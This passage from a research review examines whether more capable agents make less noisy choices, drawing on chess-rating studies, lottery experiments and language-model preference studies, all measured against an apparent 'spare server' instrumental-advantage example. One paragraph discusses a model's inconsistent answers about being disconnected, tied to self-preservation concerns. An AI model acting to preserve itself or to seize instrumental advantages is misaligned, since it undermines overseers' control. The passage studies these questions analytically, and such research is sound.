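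2λ(2p − 1),

where p is the correct probability that it was the left box. On a scale from 0 for a wrong answer to 1 for a right one, β equals 2λ.

| Sampling temperature | λ | β on a 0-to-1 scale | Probability of reserving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Infinite | Infinite | 1 |
| 0.5 | 13.25 | 26.5 | 0.533 |
| 1 | 8.93 | 17.9 | 0.522 |

The appendix of the same paper lists λ as 26.49 and 17.86 at the two positive temperatures, exactly twice the values in the main text. The larger figures are probably regression slopes that include the factor of 2 in the formula. If they are the actual values of λ, each finite β in the table should be twice as large.

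If all the noise came from sampling the final letter, halving the temperature would double β. The estimate rose by only about 48%, probably because the model reasons in writing first, so temperature also affects each step of its calculation. But the standard errors are large enough that the data are consistent with both a doubling and no change.

The infinite β at temperature 0 means that the correct probabilities perfectly separated the model's answers, but it doesn't show that the model would act on every advantage, however small. Huang and colleagues built their scenarios from probabilities in steps of one fifth, so the closest probabilities short of an exact tie were 10/19 and 9/19. The difference in expected utility was about 0.053, more than ten times the spare server's advantage. A model with a small fixed bias could pass this test and still fail to respond to a margin of 0.005.

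### Separating precision from lapses

A single fitted β also does not distinguish between different kinds of mistakes. An agent whose only noise is a lapse rate of ε = 0.1 picks the better of two options 95% of the time at any positive margin. If researchers tested it only at a margin of 0.5, fitting a softmax model would give a β of 5.9, and the model would wrongly predict that the agent reserves the spare server 50.7% of the time.

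Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, estimate several sources of error together. In each round of a game, the model picks a number from 0 to 10, such as how much to contribute to a shared fund. The probability of picking action a is

P(a) = (1 − ε)[(1 − ω)P_full(a) + ωP_one(a)] + ε/11.

P_full is a softmax choice by an agent that considers every remaining round, and P_one is a softmax choice by an agent that considers only the current round. Both use the same β, called decision precision. ω is the probability that the agent considers only the current round, and ε is the lapse rate. Abels and colleagues also estimate a bias b, which adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of repeating the previous action, and how much the agent discounts later rounds.

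They infer the agent's preferences at the same time, as weights on its own earnings, the other player's earnings, inequality and the environment. A low contribution could come from indifference to the other player, short-sightedness or a lapse, and the cause can't be identified from one choice. They therefore use 500 random scenarios per game and tell the model exactly what rule the other player follows. The weights must add up to a fixed total, because otherwise doubling them all and halving β would leave the predicted softmax choices unchanged.

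Abels and colleagues applied this method to Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B at a sampling temperature of 0.6. The joint model predicted new choices better than versions that left out some of these errors or assumed optimal planning, and a model fitted to one game helped predict choices in the others. Preferences estimated from standard questionnaire-style tasks did not consistently predict choices in the games. These results are good evidence that noise in strategic choices has more than one component, and that an estimate from simple one-off choices may not transfer to longer tasks. However, β in the joint model also includes any mismatch between the researchers' computed values and the language model's own evaluations, so it isn't a pure measure of randomness.

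The way software reads replies can also add apparent lapses. After Foster gave Nemotron the random-number tool, only 85.5% of its first 3,024 decisions were valid. Most of the invalid replies hit the length limit or requested a number in a format the software didn't recognize. Foster raised the limit and accepted more formats. With Qwen3.8, an initial limit of 16,384 tokens cut off 285 of 3,024 replies, nearly all at k = 4 and k = 8. Dropping those replies would have removed mainly the longest deliberations, and counting them as random choices would have made the model look less reliable than it was.

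### From payoffs to instrumental advantages

The portfolio returns, game prizes and correct answers in these experiments follow directly from the choice. An instrumental margin may be noisier, because the model must also work out how a means would help later. Abels and colleagues include one game with such a margin. Two players draw on a shared stock that grows back but collapses if they take too much. In some versions, a larger stock also makes each unit of effort more productive. Leaving some of the stock can raise a player's earnings in later rounds, even when taking more would earn more in the current one. An agent that looks only one round ahead misses this benefit, so ω partly measures how often the agent overlooks an instrumental advantage altogether.

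Restraint in this game can also come from caring about the environment, since the environmental score rises with the stock. The games last from one to five rounds, so comparing otherwise identical situations with different numbers of rounds left could help separate the two motives. In the last round, leaving stock behind can't raise later earnings, so any restraint must have another cause. Even a purely selfish player may hold back, for example, because effort costs tokens and crowding lowers its return. Extra restraint in earlier rounds would then suggest a response to the instrumental advantage of leaving stock behind. Varying how fast the stock grows back would change the size of that advantage, and reordering and rewording the prompt would help distinguish a real response from a fixed quirk.

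## Evidence on whether ability lowers noise

The strongest evidence that ability lowers noise comes from people, especially chess players. Ratings measure their skill, and a computer program can evaluate every legal move, so researchers can see how reliably players of each strength pick the better of two moves.

### Chess players

Regan and Haworth (2011), in *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, used the program Rybka 3 to evaluate positions from tournament games between players with nearly equal Elo ratings. Masters have ratings of at least 2200, and recent world champions about 2800. The study excluded the first eight turns of each game and positions in which one side was more than three pawns ahead.

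Their formula differs from softmax. A move that is worse than the best one by δ gets a weight of

y = exp[−(δ/s)ᶜ].

If the best move has probability p₀, this move has probability p₀ raised to the power 1/y, with p₀ set so that all the probabilities add up to 1. The sensitivity parameter, s, is measured in pawns, and a player with a smaller s notices finer differences. The consistency parameter, c, mainly affects how well the player avoids clearly bad moves.

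Players of every level made larger errors when one side was ahead, so Regan and Haworth scaled down the differences in such positions. They suggest that people judge differences in proportion to the overall advantage, which resembles the range effect in contextual utility. The table gives their estimates for games from 2006 to 2009.

| Elo rating | Sensitivity s | Consistency c | Plays the program's first choice | Average error (scaled pawns) |
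|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2700 | 0.080 | 0.513 | 56.3% | 0.056 |
| 2400 | 0.100 | 0.492 | 51.8% | 0.074 |
| 2100 | 0.130 | 0.471 | 47.7% | 0.102 |
| 1900 | 0.153 | 0.457 | 45.0% | 0.125 |
| 1600 | 0.168 | 0.436 | 42.9% | 0.137 |

As player ratings rise from 1600 to 2700, s falls by about half. The relationship was also stable over time. For players rated 2500, s was 0.091 in the late 1970s, 0.092 in the early 1990s and 0.093 in the late 2000s.

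The formula also shows how much skill matters for small advantages. Suppose a position has only two reasonable moves.

| Difference between the moves (scaled pawns) | Better move, player rated 1600 | Better move, player rated 2700 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 55% | 56% |
| 0.05 | 60% | 63% |
| 0.50 | 75% | 86% |

Two players 1,100 rating points apart differ clearly in how often they find the better move when the moves are half a pawn apart, but hardly at all when the moves are a hundredth of a pawn apart. At a hundredth of a pawn, both players also find the better move more often than softmax would predict. A softmax player who found it 86% of the time at half a pawn would find it only 51% of the time at a hundredth.

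The predictions for the tiniest differences are the least reliable. When the program rated several moves as exactly equal, players chose the first one on its list significantly more often than the others. Regan and Haworth corrected for this by subtracting 0.03 pawns from the ratings of the later moves, three times the smallest difference in the table. They suspect the first move had looked better at a shallow level of analysis, which would also make it more attractive to a person.

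Players earn high ratings by choosing good moves, so some relationship between rating and s was inevitable, and only its size and smoothness are informative. The estimates also include systematic mistakes as noise. The study has no repeated choices by the same player in the same position, so a player who would always choose the same wrong move can't be distinguished from one who chose it by chance. The program played at a level of roughly 2650 to 2700, so some of the strongest players' apparent errors may have been good moves that it undervalued.

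### Practice

Experience with a task might also make people's choices less noisy. In Ochs's matching pennies game, the estimated β rose from about 1.8 in the first 16 rounds to 3.3 in rounds 33 to 48, which looks like evidence of learning. *Doing statistical game theory* (Turocy 2016) reproduces those estimates and lists the choice frequencies behind them, so we can check whether both players improved.

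The next table lists β for each role. β is the log-odds of the players' choices divided by the difference in expected payoff, given what their opponents actually did. A negative β means that players in that role mostly chose the move with the lower expected payoff.

| Rounds | β for Row | β for Column |
|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 0.5 | 9.1 |
| 17–32 | 1.1 | 2.7 |
| 33–48 | 3.1 | 3.4 |
| 49–52 | −1.5 | −9.2 |

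Only Row's β rises over the first 48 rounds. Column's β starts high, because Column players chose the better move 63% of the time even though it paid only slightly more, and then falls. In the last four rounds, players in both roles mostly chose the worse move. The apparent rise in β therefore comes from fitting a single β to two groups that were changing in different ways.

Estimates of β from small samples are also imprecise. Turocy simulated 100 sets of 50 plays by players whose true β was 1.5, and the standard method produced estimates from 0 to 5.2. Ochs's blocks were larger, so chance affects them less, but in a small experiment a rise from 1.8 to 3.3 would be little evidence of a real change. The game also doesn't hold difficulty constant, because each player's opponents are learning too. Overall, these data are weak evidence that practice reduces noise.

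### Cognitive ability and risky choices

Several earlier experiments had suggested that more intelligent people are less averse to risk. Andersson, Holm and colleagues (2016) studied this question in *Risk Aversion Relates to Cognitive Ability* and concluded that ability is related to random decision-making rather than to risk aversion. The 2013 version of the paper describes the experiments in detail.

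Andersson and colleagues recruited adults from the general Danish population, 2,334 of whom completed the first experiment and 1,396 the second. In each experiment, participants made ten choices between a safer and a riskier lottery. Someone who cared only about expected winnings would take the safer lottery twice in the first list and five times in the second, while someone who chose at random would take it five times on average in either list.

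Errors therefore make a mildly cautious person look too cautious in the first list and not cautious enough in the second. If less able people make more errors, ability should appear to reduce caution in the first experiment and increase it in the second. As predicted, the correlation between scores on a 20-question reasoning test and the number of safe choices was −0.07 in the first experiment and +0.11 in the second.

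Andersson and colleagues then fitted a version of contextual utility with normally distributed noise, in which risk aversion and noise could vary with the test score. The noise parameter averaged about 0.23 and fell by 0.009 with each additional correct answer, but risk aversion did not change significantly. In the logistic version, a person one standard deviation above the average score (about three more correct answers) would have a λ of roughly 8.0, and a person one standard deviation below would have 6.2. The higher scorer would reserve the spare server 51.0% of the time, and the lower scorer 50.8%.

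The difference in noise is statistically clear but far too small to make an advantage of 0.005 decisive. Being ten years older had about as large an effect in the opposite direction. The result is also a correlation, so it doesn't show that ability itself reduces noise. People with higher scores may have paid more attention to an online experiment. However, the pattern persisted when Andersson and colleagues used other models of error, including some with lapses. They also cite two earlier studies in which people with lower ability switched back and forth within a list more often.

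### Decisiveness in language models

Evidence about language models is harder to interpret, partly because researchers don't know how much a model values each outcome. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models to choose between two outcomes at a time from a set of 500, which ranged from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. For most experiments, they asked each question ten times at a sampling temperature of 1, and they presented each pair in both orders.

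They fitted a random utility model in which each outcome has an average utility μ and a variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is

Φ[(μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)].

Models with higher scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, had more decisive preferences, and the fitted utilities predicted their choices more accurately. They also had fewer preference cycles among three outcomes. The rate fell below 1% for the largest models, compared with the 25% expected if each choice were a coin toss.

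These results show that the larger models are far from choosing at random, but they don't show that β rises with ability, because choices reveal only the product βΔ. A larger model may be more decisive because its utility differences between outcomes are larger, even if its β is the same.

Low cycle rates have the same limitation. A softmax agent whose log-odds are 3 for x over y, 3 for y over z and 6 for x over z produces a cycle only 0.4% of the time. With log-odds of 0.05, 0.05 and 0.1, the rate is almost 25%. Since most of the 500 outcomes have little in common, many of the utility gaps are probably large, and a low average rate is weak evidence about choices between nearly equal options.

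A stable bias can also look like precision. A model that always preferred the outcome with the longer description would be perfectly decisive and would never produce a preference cycle. A utility function would fit its choices exactly, but it would measure description length.

Position bias can have the opposite effect, because Mazeika and colleagues average the two orders. Suppose the utilities contribute 1 to the log-odds of picking the better outcome, and listing that outcome first adds 4 while listing it second subtracts 4. The model then picks the better outcome 99% of the time in one order and 5% in the other, for an average of 52%. Without position bias, it would pick the better outcome 73% of the time. A larger model could thus appear more decisive only because it has less position bias.

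Mazeika and colleagues interpret position bias as a way of expressing indifference when the prompt requires a choice. GPT-4o, for example, always picked option A when choosing between $3,000 and a car, whichever was listed first. It consistently picked the money at $10,000 and the car at $1,000. Averaging the two orders also made the fitted utilities much better at predicting other choices. These results are good evidence that the models have preferences despite the bias. But an agent in use sees the options in only one order, so a small advantage within this range of indifference would not affect its choice.

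The rankings for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini were stable when Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions, reworded them or added typos. The average utilities also stayed almost perfectly correlated when the sampling temperature changed. But a correlation doesn't depend on the overall scale of the utilities, which is what a change in noise would alter. A model can therefore keep the same ranking while choosing much more or less noisily.

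Mazeika and colleagues tested instrumental value directly with 20 scenarios in which each of two starting situations could lead to either of two final outcomes. One situation might lead to the good outcome with a 70% chance, and the other with a 20% chance. If a model values the situations only as means, the utilities it assigns them should reflect these chances. Larger models' utilities fit this pattern better, but the fit was much worse when the probabilities were unrealistic, such as when hard work made a promotion less likely.

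This is evidence that more capable models recognize instrumental advantages better. But if the good outcome is worth 1 and the bad one 0, the margin in that example is 0.5, a hundred times the margin in the spare-server example. The models also didn't always act on their utilities. On open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option only somewhat more than 60% of the time.

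Two other works also suggest that ability lowers noise, though neither measures noise separately. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (Reusens, Goethals and Martens, 2026) summarizes a 2025 study by Cedro and colleagues, which found that larger and newer models had sharper and more stable preferences than smaller and older ones in choices such as whether to accept a discount in return for a longer wait. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that larger models generally scored higher on a broad set of rationality tests. Those tests range from logic problems to questionnaires about self-reflection, so a higher score need not mean less noisy choices.

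### Variance as a share of error

Hägele and colleagues measured variation directly by running models on the same task at least 30 times. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs, and questions about AI safety. For the science and general-knowledge questions, they also changed the worked examples in the prompt between runs, so the variance they measured there reflects both random sampling and sensitivity to context.

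Their main measure, error-incoherence (variance as a share of total error), can't stand in for β. Suppose a model passes a software test with probability p. With squared error, the bias term is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p). They add up to 1 − p, so error-incoherence equals p, the pass rate.

The same calculation works for the spare server if we count starting without it as an error.

| β | Total error | Variance | Error-incoherence |
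|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.488 | 0.250 | 51% |
| 100 | 0.378 | 0.235 | 62% |
| 1000 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 99% |

As the agent becomes less noisy, its variance falls almost to zero while its error-incoherence rises almost to 100%, because it usually gets right the same choices that it occasionally gets wrong. Over many software tests, error-incoherence is the chance that a second run passes a test that the first run failed, so a high value means that trying again often helps, whether failures are common or rare.

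### Reasoning length and model size

Hägele and colleagues found that error-incoherence was higher on questions that took more reasoning or more actions, across the tasks and leading models they tested. On the science questions, bias and variance both increased with reasoning length, but variance increased faster, so the answers varied more and variance made up a larger share of the error. But models also reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty could be the cause.

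Hägele and colleagues partly avoided this problem by comparing longer and shorter answers to the same question. The longer answers were more inconsistent but similarly accurate, so this probably reflects higher variance, though the extra reasoning may not have caused it.

Larger reasoning budgets, by contrast, improved accuracy and slightly lowered error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. When total error and the share of it due to variance both fall, variance must fall too, so more deliberation probably reduced noise in the other models, as averaging several answers did for o4-mini.

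To study the effect of model size, Hägele and colleagues grouped general-knowledge questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them. Larger models were more accurate in every group. Error-incoherence fell with model size on the easiest questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest, though the trend on the hardest was noisy. They found similar patterns on the science questions and in the Gemma 3 family, but Llama 3 was an exception on the hardest general-knowledge questions.

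The separate trends in bias and variance explain the difference. Bias fell with model size at about the same rate in every group, but variance fell much more slowly on the hardest questions. If squared bias falls in proportion to N⁻ᵃ and variance in proportion to N⁻ᵇ, where N is the model's size, the ratio of variance to squared bias changes in proportion to Nᵃ⁻ᵇ. If a = 0.6 and b = 0.3, a model ten times as large has a quarter of the squared bias and half the variance, so the ratio doubles even though the model's answers vary less.

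On easy questions, larger models' remaining errors may come mainly from a few questions that they consistently get wrong. Greater ability would then lower error-incoherence by removing occasional errors before consistent ones.

Hägele and colleagues also trained small models, with about 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical function. As model size increased, bias fell much faster than variance. The models always chose their most likely next token, so the variance came from different starting points and not from random sampling. The experiment therefore measures how reliably a model reaches a goal from different situations, but gives little evidence about whether it would repeat the same choice in the same situation.

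One of their examples is closer to the usual worries about self-preservation. When they repeatedly asked Sonnet 4 a question about being disconnected, its answer switched between two options on almost every run. They chose this example because its variance was among the highest in the set. It shows that a model can be very inconsistent on such a question, but not whether the margin between the options was small or the noise was large.

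They also report a survey in which five people ranked 60 animals, people, organizations and AI models by intelligence, and six others ranked the same 60 by how coherently they pursued goals. The more intelligent the first group judged an entity to be, the less coherent the second group tended to judge it. These rankings are impressions, and an entity with many competing goals could look incoherent even if it made every choice precisely.

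### Fixed tasks and harder tasks

Studies can test whether ability lowers noise on the same task or whether more able agents are less noisy in the tasks people give them. These are different questions, and the table shows which one each study addresses.

| Study | What differs | What happens to the task |
|---|---|---|
| Regan and Haworth | Chess rating | Same game, but stronger players face stronger opponents |
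| Turocy | Practice | Same payoffs, but opponents also learn |
| Andersson and colleagues | Reasoning score | Same lists of lotteries |
| Mazeika and colleagues | Model capability | Same outcomes, but not always the same pairs |
| Hägele and colleagues, by model size | Model size | Same questions |
| Hägele and colleagues, by reasoning length | Question difficulty | Same model, harder questions |

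In Mazeika and colleagues' study, the pairs varied because the procedure kept selecting new comparisons between outcomes that seemed close in utility for the model being tested.

The studies that came closest to holding the task fixed mostly support the view that ability lowers noise. The evidence is strongest for chess, modest for lotteries, and mixed for language models, whose variance fell with size but only slowly on hard questions. The comparison by reasoning length shows that difficulty has the opposite effect, with the same model becoming more variable as questions get harder. None of these studies raises ability and difficulty together, as happens when people give each new model harder work.

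The chess estimates show roughly how the two effects could cancel. By Regan and Haworth's formula, a player rated 2700 choosing between moves 0.20 scaled pawns apart is about as reliable as a player rated 1600 choosing between moves 0.50 apart. If the stronger player's options were 2.5 times closer in value, an observer who saw only how often each player found the better move would detect no effect of skill.

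Studies of newer models don't yet settle whether ability lowers noise. Foster's matching pennies experiment included more recent models, but it compared one model from each of six families instead of successive generations. A direct test would give successive models the same choices with known utility margins, including very small ones, and repeat the test with choices from the hardest jobs each model does. Swapping the order of the options would separate a stable bias from noise, and fixing the payoffs in advance would prevent larger utility gaps from being mistaken for greater precision.
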